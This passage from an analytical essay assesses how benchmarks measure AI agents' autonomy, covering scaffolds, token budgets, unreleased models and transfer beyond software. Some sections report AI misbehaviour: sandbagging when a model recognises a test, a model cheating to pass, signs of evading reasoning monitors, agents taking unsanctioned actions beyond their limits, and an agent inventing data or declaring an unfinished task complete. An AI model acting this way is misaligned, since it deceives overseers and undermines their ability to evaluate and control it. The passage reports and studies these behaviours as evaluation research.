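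Some of this decline follows from how the researchers lengthened the tasks. They recommend inserting extra steps into operating system and database tasks, and joining several independent tasks into one for web and robot work. An agent that passes 70% of single tasks should pass only about 24% of sets of four, even if its performance on each task stays the same. Performance fell fastest in the domains suited to joining tasks, so the difference between domains may partly reflect the method.

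Wang and colleagues also had a language model sort the failures into seven types. Most (72.5%) were errors in carrying out the task, such as misreading the instructions, planning badly or building on an earlier mistake. The rest came from forgetting, limited memory and false assumptions. In one example, an agent told not to modify sensitive system files later ran a script that deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. The researchers conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix such failures, and that agents need better planning, memory and checking. However, the models they tested were well behind the frontier by the time the paper appeared, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion.

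*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models in 10,664 runs on four families of synthetic tasks. In the most agentic family, the agent follows a chain of links and can see each link only after inspecting the previous one. Success fell quickly as the chain grew.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
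| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

Performance fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. DeepSeek-V3's 67% at eight steps implies about 95% accuracy per step, which would give 45% at sixteen. On long runs of the other tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered after a mistake. These results probably differ from those of Kapoor and colleagues because of how visible the mistakes were. A failed command usually returns an error message, whereas Mittal describes mistakes that spread unnoticed because no single step looks wrong.

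Mittal's models are old or small, so the table shows how errors can compound rather than how current agents perform. His projections for real benchmarks are unsound. He predicts 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average per-step accuracy of 61%, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

SlopCodeBench, which has results for current models, makes an agent repeatedly extend its own code across 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. On Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra at its highest listed effort passes the core tests at 69% of checkpoints. It passes every test for the new checkpoint at 32% of checkpoints, and at 16% when failures carried over from earlier checkpoints also count. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show the same pattern. Strict scoring may count some harmless slips as failures, but the drop from 32% to 16% suggests that even the best agents' early mistakes still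 cause failures later.

Whether reliability is improving depends on how one measures it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) assessed agents on consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as rewording, and how well they predict their own success. It found only small overall gains over 24 months of model releases, and larger models were often less consistent. Yet METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, has grown about as fast as its 50% horizon. These results are compatible because agents can complete longer tasks at the same success rate while remaining just as erratic on tasks at the edge of their ability. METR's result is the more relevant one for someone delegating work of a fixed length, but it gives little reassurance to someone who always gives agents the hardest work they can manage.

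### What a change of scaffold does

When METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both.

| Model | 50% horizon, Vivaria | 50% horizon, Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

The largest change is about a third in either direction. METR found a statistically significant difference in task scores only for GPT-4o and o3, which both scored higher in Vivaria. Changes this size matter little for a trend in which horizons grow several-fold a year.

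On ARC-AGI-3 the effect was far larger. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so an agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. It scores agents on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. Both scores were published on the same day in September 2026.

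The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. The two best scores were achieved at different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap remains when the effort is equal (62.7% against 98.6% at the maximum). With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. The best run cost about $19,000 in the Provider Adapter, against $26,000 in the Standard harness.

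OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why memory matters so much here. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. Mittal found a similar effect on a small scale, where shortening the agents' history made their success fall faster as tasks grew.

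Comparing scores from different scaffolds gives a misleading picture of progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison. The fair comparison is between their Standard scores, 7.8% for Sol and 62.7% for Astra, which is still an eightfold rise between models released within months of each other.

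The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), built by Kapoor and colleagues, runs many models through shared scaffolds to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. One of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers using the original code and data. HAL first used its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, which has instructions written for this benchmark. Nicholas Carlini then submitted results from a scaffold using Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the HAL team, compares the results from the two scaffolds.

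| Model, in order of release | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 scores highest of the four models in CORE-Agent and lowest in Claude Code. Opus 4.5 scores 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code, and correcting grading errors later raised the 78% to 95%. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, but the difference between 42% and 78% is 16 of them.

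Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how common such reversals are, using 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. They calculate how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

*R* = A / (A + B/*t* + C/*s* + D/(*ts*)).

A is how much models differ in general, B is how much their relative strengths change from task to task, C is how much those strengths change from scaffold to scaffold, and D is everything else. The benchmark uses *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the terms containing *t* but does not change C/*s*. If C is as large as A and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, *R* cannot exceed two-thirds, however many tasks there are.

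Benchmarks ranked complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. They ranked the models themselves with a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84, and even infinitely many tasks would have raised that by at most about 0.10. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which product to use without reliably showing which model is more capable. Large differences between model generations can still be clear despite this unreliability, as they were on ARC-AGI-3, but small leads often won't be.

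### Does the scaffold count?

Sceptics can read these results as showing that agents' abilities are fragile. If Opus 4.5 loses nearly half its score outside its maker's scaffold, a company that connects the model to its own software may never see the ability the benchmark measured. The HAL team suggests Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, and expects such tuning to favour model developers over others who build on their models.

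OpenAI replies that the scaffold is part of the system. It trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex, so it argues that a test without them measures a weakened version of the product. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, largely accepts the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him ruling out scaffolds built for the benchmark but allowing general settings available to every customer, if testers report the settings and the cost.

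Chollet's distinction also applies to general autonomy. A scaffold that records what the agent has done will help with almost any long task, so depending on it doesn't count against the agent. Instructions written for one benchmark don't carry over to other work, and an agent that needs them has shown little generality.

Some evidence suggests that newer models depend less on such instructions. In HAL's 2025 tests, scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general one, winning 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a set of SWE-bench problems. A few months later, the general-purpose Claude Code beat CORE-Agent, the scaffold built for CORE-Bench, with three of the four Claude models, by the widest margin with the newest. The HAL team also hypothesizes that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but got in the way of stronger ones.

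But Opus 4.5 didn't do well in every general scaffold. HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* shows 33% in HAL's own generalist scaffold, lower than in CORE-Agent. The model could do without the special instructions, but it still needed a good scaffold, or perhaps the one it was trained with. The ARC-AGI-3 results also leave it unclear whether dependence on scaffolds is shrinking. The better scaffold nearly tripled Sol's score and raised Astra's by only about 60%, but that brought Astra almost to the maximum, so it could not have gained much more.

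A near-perfect score in the best scaffold also does not establish that an agent is reliable elsewhere. ARC Prize notes that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is. Marcus expects plenty of trouble on open-ended real tasks.

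## Reasons to think tests understate what agents can do

Claude Opus 4.5 was the same model when it scored 42% on CORE-Bench as when it scored 78%, so anyone who saw only the first result would have underrated it. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's best performance elicitation. It covers the prompts, tools and scaffold, and how much computing the model may use. Other things can also hide ability, including safeguards that make a model refuse a task. (Forecasters have often guessed too low as well, but they were predicting the scores, so their misses don't show that the scores themselves are too low.)

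### Larger token budgets

To keep tests affordable and comparable, evaluators limit how many tokens an agent may use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt when it estimates time horizons for hacking tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million increased the frontier time horizon at 80% success from roughly 2 hours to 14, and another recent model's from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

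AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed for a success grew roughly in proportion to

(human time)^*k*, with *k* between 0.7 and 1.0.

An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

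Ordinary users can afford larger token budgets. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by AISI and the security company Irregular, attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. For comparison, METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour.

Results are mixed in areas other than hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover software work (two of them), advanced mathematics, very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical advice.

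| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual token limits were already high. AISI found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. A low limit can therefore badly understate software ability, but many published software scores come from tests with higher limits. The medical benchmark gained almost nothing from a 600-fold increase. The gains in mathematics and on the exam varied between models by nearly as much as the average gain, and the mathematics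 test had only 12 problems.

The test rules were also generous. Each agent could submit up to 999 answers, and a run on a right-or-wrong task counted as a success if any answer was correct. In half of the runs, the agent learned after each answer whether it was right. On the exam, the extra tokens added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, but larger budgets still helped in the same way. Employees can seldom keep submitting answers until one is marked correct, so some of these gains wouldn't carry over to an ordinary job.

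METR (2026) found that giving Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million barely changed its preliminary 50% horizon. This may be because METR's usual allowance is more than three times AISI's. But Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and AISI finds that newer models gain the most from extra tokens, so the result is weaker evidence about 2026 models.

Extra tokens also bring diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four agent systems budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated the quality of their solutions on an Elo scale, as in chess. Quality kept rising with budget, but at the largest budgets every system was gaining less than the 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens that come from making independent attempts.

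Some agents fail with most of their budget unused. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products using at most 5 million tokens. Some did much better without the limit, but most still fell short for other reasons. One agent handed in a partial file of 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left.

### Tuning the scaffold

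Evaluators rarely spend as long adapting a scaffold to a model as the model's developer does. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original paper and less on the others, so that paper treats its horizons as lower bounds. In a 2025 forecasting study cited by the same source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

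Scaffolds also affect cost. In data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found cases in which changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. After controlling for price and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the differences in performance than models did. They warn that most of the scaffolds in the data were built for one benchmark and may not help elsewhere. They also measured gains against a single general-purpose scaffold, and a different baseline would have changed the size of those gains.

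Two commercial scaffolds did not clearly give models longer time horizons than METR's simple ones, which suggests that the simple ones were not holding the models back. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a plain loop of actions and results, using Claude Opus 4.5. It compared Codex with Triframe, which generates several possible actions and picks the best, using GPT-5. When METR resampled the data many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

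That is good evidence against a large hidden gain from popular products, though it doesn't show that METR's scaffolds are the best possible. Claude Code and Codex are designed for a user who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, even though no user was there to reply, and METR thinks small changes, such as telling agents not to give up early, could help moderately. Scaffolds may also matter less as models improve. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments on ARC-AGI-3 in which a stronger model or more reasoning often helped more than switching scaffold variants. All of those variants had parts designed for that benchmark, so the experiments don't show how a model would do without them.

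### Tests that have become too easy

A model that passes the hardest tasks in a test may be able to do much harder ones. Models have reached this point on METR's suite and are close to it on AISI's hacking suite. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview passed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. AISI kept the low limit partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon.

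The later 14-hour figure is less reliable than the rise from 2 hours suggests. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the estimate extends the fitted curve beyond any task AISI gave the models. AISI also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

The true horizon may be above the limit of the test without being far above it. A bound from one kind of task also does not apply to another. AISI's tests of complete network attacks start after the agent has gained access, and the networks have no active defences, so even a perfect score would not show how well the agent would do against a company trying to stop it.

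### Unreleased models

Companies use some models internally before they release them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before releasing it, and says Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally first. METR measures public models, sometimes well after they come out, and skips some. If horizons double every 89 days, a model six months ahead of the best public model would have about four times its horizon.

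Companies may withhold more of their capable models in future. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that outsiders may find the abilities of unreleased models especially hard to assess.

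METR has tested some models before their release, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a weak source because it is a machine-made summary, states that METR found none of these models significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented by May 19. If that is right, the internal models were at most two or three months ahead, or roughly a factor of two in time horizon at the 89-day doubling rate.

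The companies could withdraw from the exercise without METR disclosing it. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to its conclusions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. These arrangements would make it easier to miss a large lead, but they don't show that there was one. The finding is also from the spring, before the Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October.

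A newer version of a model can be more capable even if its name stays the same. After testing one version of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer one, which completed the simulated attack The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

Most published research lags much further behind the frontier than METR's or AISI's does. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of 4,766 papers, in which the median paper tested models 10.85 points below the frontier on Epoch's index. That is more than half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Such a paper may describe its own models correctly, but a reader who takes its result as current will usually underestimate what AI can do.

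### Refusals, missing tools and faulty tasks

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and most tests count a refusal as a failure. METR received two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol for its test, the ordinary one and one that OpenAI called "railfree". METR did not report separate scores for the two, so its results don't show how much refusals lowered the model's score.

Whether to correct for refusals depends on who will use the agent. Someone using the public version will meet the same refusals, so the uncorrected score is accurate for them. That score is too low for assessing what a thief could do with a stolen copy or what the developer could do internally.

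McFadyen and colleagues ran Humanity's Last Exam and the medical benchmark without tools, though many users let their models search the web and run code. An exam without tools can still be a fair test of what a model knows, but it is a poor guide to what an agent can do.

Faulty tests also fail correct work, as they did on SWE-bench, and some of these faults go unnoticed until agents improve. When the HAL team built CORE-Bench, the best score was about 20%. Claude Opus 4.5 later solved some tasks by correct methods that the team hadn't expected, but the automatic scorer rejected its answers. The team checked by hand, accepted eight of these answers, and dropped a task that nobody could reproduce any more. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* concludes that the last unsolved tasks on a benchmark often stay unsolved because of grading bugs.

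*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple's App Store. The whole task took the agent about 45 minutes, including publishing a privacy policy and filling in the review forms. The researchers judged that four of the obstacles it met were not its fault, though a benchmark might have counted them against it.

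They also found failings that a pass from an automatic grader would have hidden. The agent lost track of login details it had received and recovered only after a prompt. It may also have invented data to avoid asking for help, and the app's quality fell short even though it passed Apple's review. An automatic score could have understated the agent's progress and overstated the quality of its work in the same run.

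### Recognizing a test and holding back

A model that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Ivanov, a LessWrong contributor, quotes an experiment from METR's report on GPT-5 in which METR planted fake labels in some tasks. GPT-5 refused more often when the label described a test of dangerous hacking abilities or gave refusal as the desired behaviour. It rarely mentioned the label in its final answer, so cues about a test can lower a score without leaving an obvious trace in the output.

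It is much less clear how often this affects ordinary scores. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not publish how often these occurred or an estimate of their effect on its score. The evidence on GPT-5 is also mixed, since when it offered further help to a non-existent user, it had apparently not realized that it was in an automated test.

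METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR's 2025 progress report supports this with an AI system's review of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions designed to reveal whether the results were misleading. The review works only if the model's reasoning reflects what it is doing, and the checklist works only if OpenAI knew and disclosed the relevant facts.

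A model can also recognize a test without changing its behaviour because of it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found that GPT-5 tended to behave more honestly when it was aware of being tested. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo no longer regards this correlation as clear evidence that the awareness caused the honesty.

Most known misbehaviour in capability tests pushes scores up. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheated to pass, which is the opposite of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Sandbagging would matter most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score might lead a company to delay or restrict a model. According to METR's June 2026 progress report, the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitors that read it were likely to work. That finding is less reassuring for later models, because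 there are signs that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading such monitors.

### Many agents at once

METR's headline tests measure one agent, but a user can start several and keep the best result, or divide a project between them. Whether this extends what agents can do depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. The shorter attempts helped most on the exam and the medical questions, where each answer stands alone, and least on software, mathematics and other work that an agent builds up over many steps.

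The network attack in The Last Ones required 30 million tokens. One agent with 100 million tokens would have enough, but ten agents with 10 million each would all run out if they worked separately. Dividing the work might avoid this, if the parts can be done at the same time and someone can fit them together.

Evidence on teams of agents is limited. Triframe and Claude Code can both use several copies of a model within a run, and METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code over a single simple loop. But these are small teams following one plan. A hundred agents that each complete a separate one-hour job could save a company a great deal of labour without having a longer time horizon. Testing agents one at a time may therefore greatly understate how much work they can do, while only slightly understating how long a task they can handle.

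### Unsanctioned actions

In 2026, agents under test took unsanctioned actions on real systems, without a human plan and outside the conditions an evaluator had prepared. These incidents are therefore some of the best evidence for the fourth premise of the argument for growing autonomy.

These incidents are much weaker evidence of reliability. People hear about the attempts that at least partly succeeded, and nobody can estimate a success rate without a count of the failures. An agent trying to break into a system also usually learns at once whether it has got in. METR found in the spring that the companies' internal agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. It thought they could plausibly start a small operation without permission but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. The incidents also depended on the agents' willingness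 to exceed limits, and an equally capable but more obedient model would have produced none.

### The level of the curve or its slope

Like errors in the human times, these problems change the measured doubling time only if they grow or shrink. If a test understates an agent's horizon by a factor *m*, and *m* doubles in a year, the true horizon doubles one more time that year than the measured horizon does.

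Token limits do seem to change the slope, at least for hacking. AISI found that for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower limit, or about 2.6 doublings a year. A trend 60% steeper would have about 4.1 doublings a year, or one every 2.9 months, and *m* would have nearly tripled in a year. This is only an illustration, because the two estimates cover different periods. The steeper trend also depends on few models and on time horizons near or beyond the length of the suite's longest tasks.

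Saturation flattens the measured curve, and grading errors that only strong agents expose would too. If internal models are ahead of public ones by a constant amount of time, including them moves the curve to an earlier date without changing its slope. Wildeford's claim that the recent acceleration is visible only when internal models are included therefore requires their lead to be growing. Refusals would affect the slope only if safeguards became stricter or looser over time.

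Tests can understate agents' abilities in some ways while overstating them in others, as sceptics argue. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers on the same issues, so its horizons may be several times too long for judging whether agents can replace experienced staff. AISI's larger token budget lengthened the frontier hacking horizon about sevenfold. If both effects applied to the same tasks, they would roughly cancel out. But they come from different kinds of work, and METR's own check suggests that token limits matter much less on its software tasks.

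In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview, METR researcher David Rein says sceptics have a legitimate concern that developers concentrate on software and that scores there overstate ability elsewhere. AISI finds that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, such as in code, hacking and mathematics, and may help less where feedback is missing or delayed. Better elicitation could therefore raise scores most in the fields where agents are already strongest, making their abilities look more uneven.

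## Whether gains in software carry over to other work

Premise 3 is that the ability agents show on software tasks extends to other kinds of work. One hypothesis that supports it is that agents have a general ability to plan, use tools and correct mistakes, which shows first in software because software has the best tools and tests. Other fields should then improve at a similar pace after a delay, even without special effort from developers. A rival hypothesis is that agents become good at whatever developers can easily train them on, namely fields with many examples and a quick automatic check. Progress in other fields would then stall until someone built the training for them.

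These hypotheses resemble Burnham's deep and contingent worlds. We can't tell from scores alone which hypothesis is right, because companies don't publish everything they train on. Broad progress supports the first, especially if it includes fields that are hard to train on, while very uneven progress supports the second.

### METR's comparison of fields

In 2025 METR applied its time-horizon method to benchmarks from nine fields. An early version of the study compared METR's software tasks with a mathematics contest, graduate-level science questions, questions about videos, Tesla's self-driving software, and OSWorld, a benchmark of short tasks on a desktop computer.

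METR took human times from existing data where it could. For exam questions, it divided the average time people spent by the share who answered correctly, so a ten-minute question that half of people got right counts as twenty minutes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a time horizon of about 110 minutes on the science questions.

Some of these times are doubtful. The early version apparently treated a question about an hour-long video as an hour's work, although people can skip to the relevant part. The study's author answered a question about a video at least half an hour long in about three minutes, using a searchable transcript.

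According to METR's January 2026 note, time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. Doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months across fields, with a median of about 4. Over two years, a horizon that doubled every 2.5 months would grow almost 800-fold, while one that doubled every 17 months would grow less than threefold.

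The range fits the second hypothesis better, although the median suggests that progress is broad. Contest mathematics is unusually easy to train on, because it needs only text and every problem has a known answer. In the early version, the horizon for contest mathematics had grown about 50-fold in a year, while Tesla's had grown 6-fold in three years. The similar level in mathematics is also weak evidence of autonomy, because answering an exam question involves none of the tool use or changing conditions of a long job.

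### Gaps in level and gaps in growth

A field can be far behind software and still improve just as fast. If both horizons double every *d* months and software's is *R* times as long, the other field is behind by

*d* × log₂ *R* months.

A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both levels doubled every four months, the lower one would trail the higher by 21 to 27 months.

The table shows what happens if the horizons in software and the other field grow at different rates, assuming that software's horizon is now 64 times as long as the other field's and doubles every four months.

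| Doubling time in the other field | Gap after two years | Time to reach software's present horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 times | 1.5 years |
| 4 months | 64 times | 2 years |
| 6 months | 256 times | 3 years |
| 17 months | about 1,500 times | 8.5 years |

Even a field with a three-month doubling time would need six years to catch up with software, because software would be improving too. But a field can fall further behind software and still become much more capable. With a six-month doubling time, the gap quadruples in two years, yet the field reaches software's present level in three. A widening gap therefore mainly weakens forecasts for other fields that are based on progress in software.

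### Desktop work

Computer use was the outlier in METR's comparison, and agents have improved at it a great deal. A typical task in the original OSWorld benchmark takes a person about two minutes. Ho noted in an essay for Epoch AI that in 2025 people completed about 73% of the tasks and the best AI systems a little over 40%. By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a revised version.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, introduced 108 much longer tasks, the median of which takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, gathering receipts from email and a bank's website, and finding the employee's details in an old report. A new email can change the claim while the agent is working, and the agent must ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

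The benchmark checks about 27 points per task on average and reports two scores. The partial score is the average share of credit an agent earns per task, and the full-completion score is the share of tasks on which it earns all the credit. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent tested, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of tasks. It earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish. Full completion is the better guide to autonomy, because an expense claim with the wrong account code still needs a person to fix it. Partial scores are better for detecting progress when few agents finish anything.

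*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partially to computer use. Longer tasks were harder for agents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, but none of the models compared completed any over 163 minutes. Length did not fully explain difficulty, since 44% of the tasks that people could do in under half an hour were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. These shares match 4/9 and 1/9, so the group may contain as few as nine tasks.

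On the two benchmarks, the best computer-use agents in mid-2026 passed most two-minute tasks and less than a quarter of those under 45 minutes, so their 50% horizon was probably between two and 45 minutes. In mid-2025, when software horizons were about an hour and a half, METR's gap implied a computer-use horizon of one or two minutes. Three doublings over the next year would have raised it to between 7 and 18 minutes. The 2026 results are consistent with that growth and with almost none, so they can't show whether computer use is catching up with software.

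*OSWorld 2.0* found that agents failed mostly because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, or submitted work without checking it. They seldom failed for lack of skill at clicking or coding. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Editing a large codebase also requires remembering constraints, so it is surprising that models with software time horizons of many hours forget them in office work. Compilers and tests may explain the difference, because they flag broken constraints, whereas an expense form can accept a wrong claim without showing an error.

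GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also had different strengths, despite nearly equal partial scores overall. GPT-5.5 did better on tasks that need visual precision (51.2% against 43.9%), while Opus did better on tasks that require knowing when to ask the user (52.0% against 43.1%). Only six tasks were of the second kind. These differences are easier to explain if some of the skills are separate and depend on each developer's choices.

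### Office documents and freelance projects

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three tests of paid digital work other than coding: GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, with 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager prepares a price quote for medical equipment. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, gives agents tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, along with folders full of irrelevant files.

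| Test | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% (wins and ties) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 4% |

How long the tasks take people doesn't predict the order of these scores, partly because the tests use different grading and APEX-Agents' developers revised tasks to make them harder for models. The type of output also matters. GDPval's outputs are mostly text and office files, and its tasks supply all the necessary information. Outputs in the Remote Labor Index are mostly designs, animations and other visual or audio work.

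GDPval offers some of the best evidence that agents' abilities extend beyond software, because its tasks include work that a program can't easily check, such as reports and quotes. But language models are trained on an enormous number of business documents, so plentiful data could explain the result as well as an ability shared across fields could. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval's tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a client. They expect a high score to mean that people delegate more of their work to AI, without it replacing whole jobs.

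The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of premise 3. It contains 240 projects, most of them bought from experienced freelancers on Upwork, in fields including product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The index excludes work that involves physical labour or talking to the client, so even a perfect score would leave much of freelancing untested.

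The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported an initial score of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. If the model had failed all the remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%.

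Some of the rise probably comes from giving the agents more time and better tools. The first agents had an hour per project, while the July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two. But Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the developers had improved the software and extended the time limit, so newer models probably account for much of the later gain.

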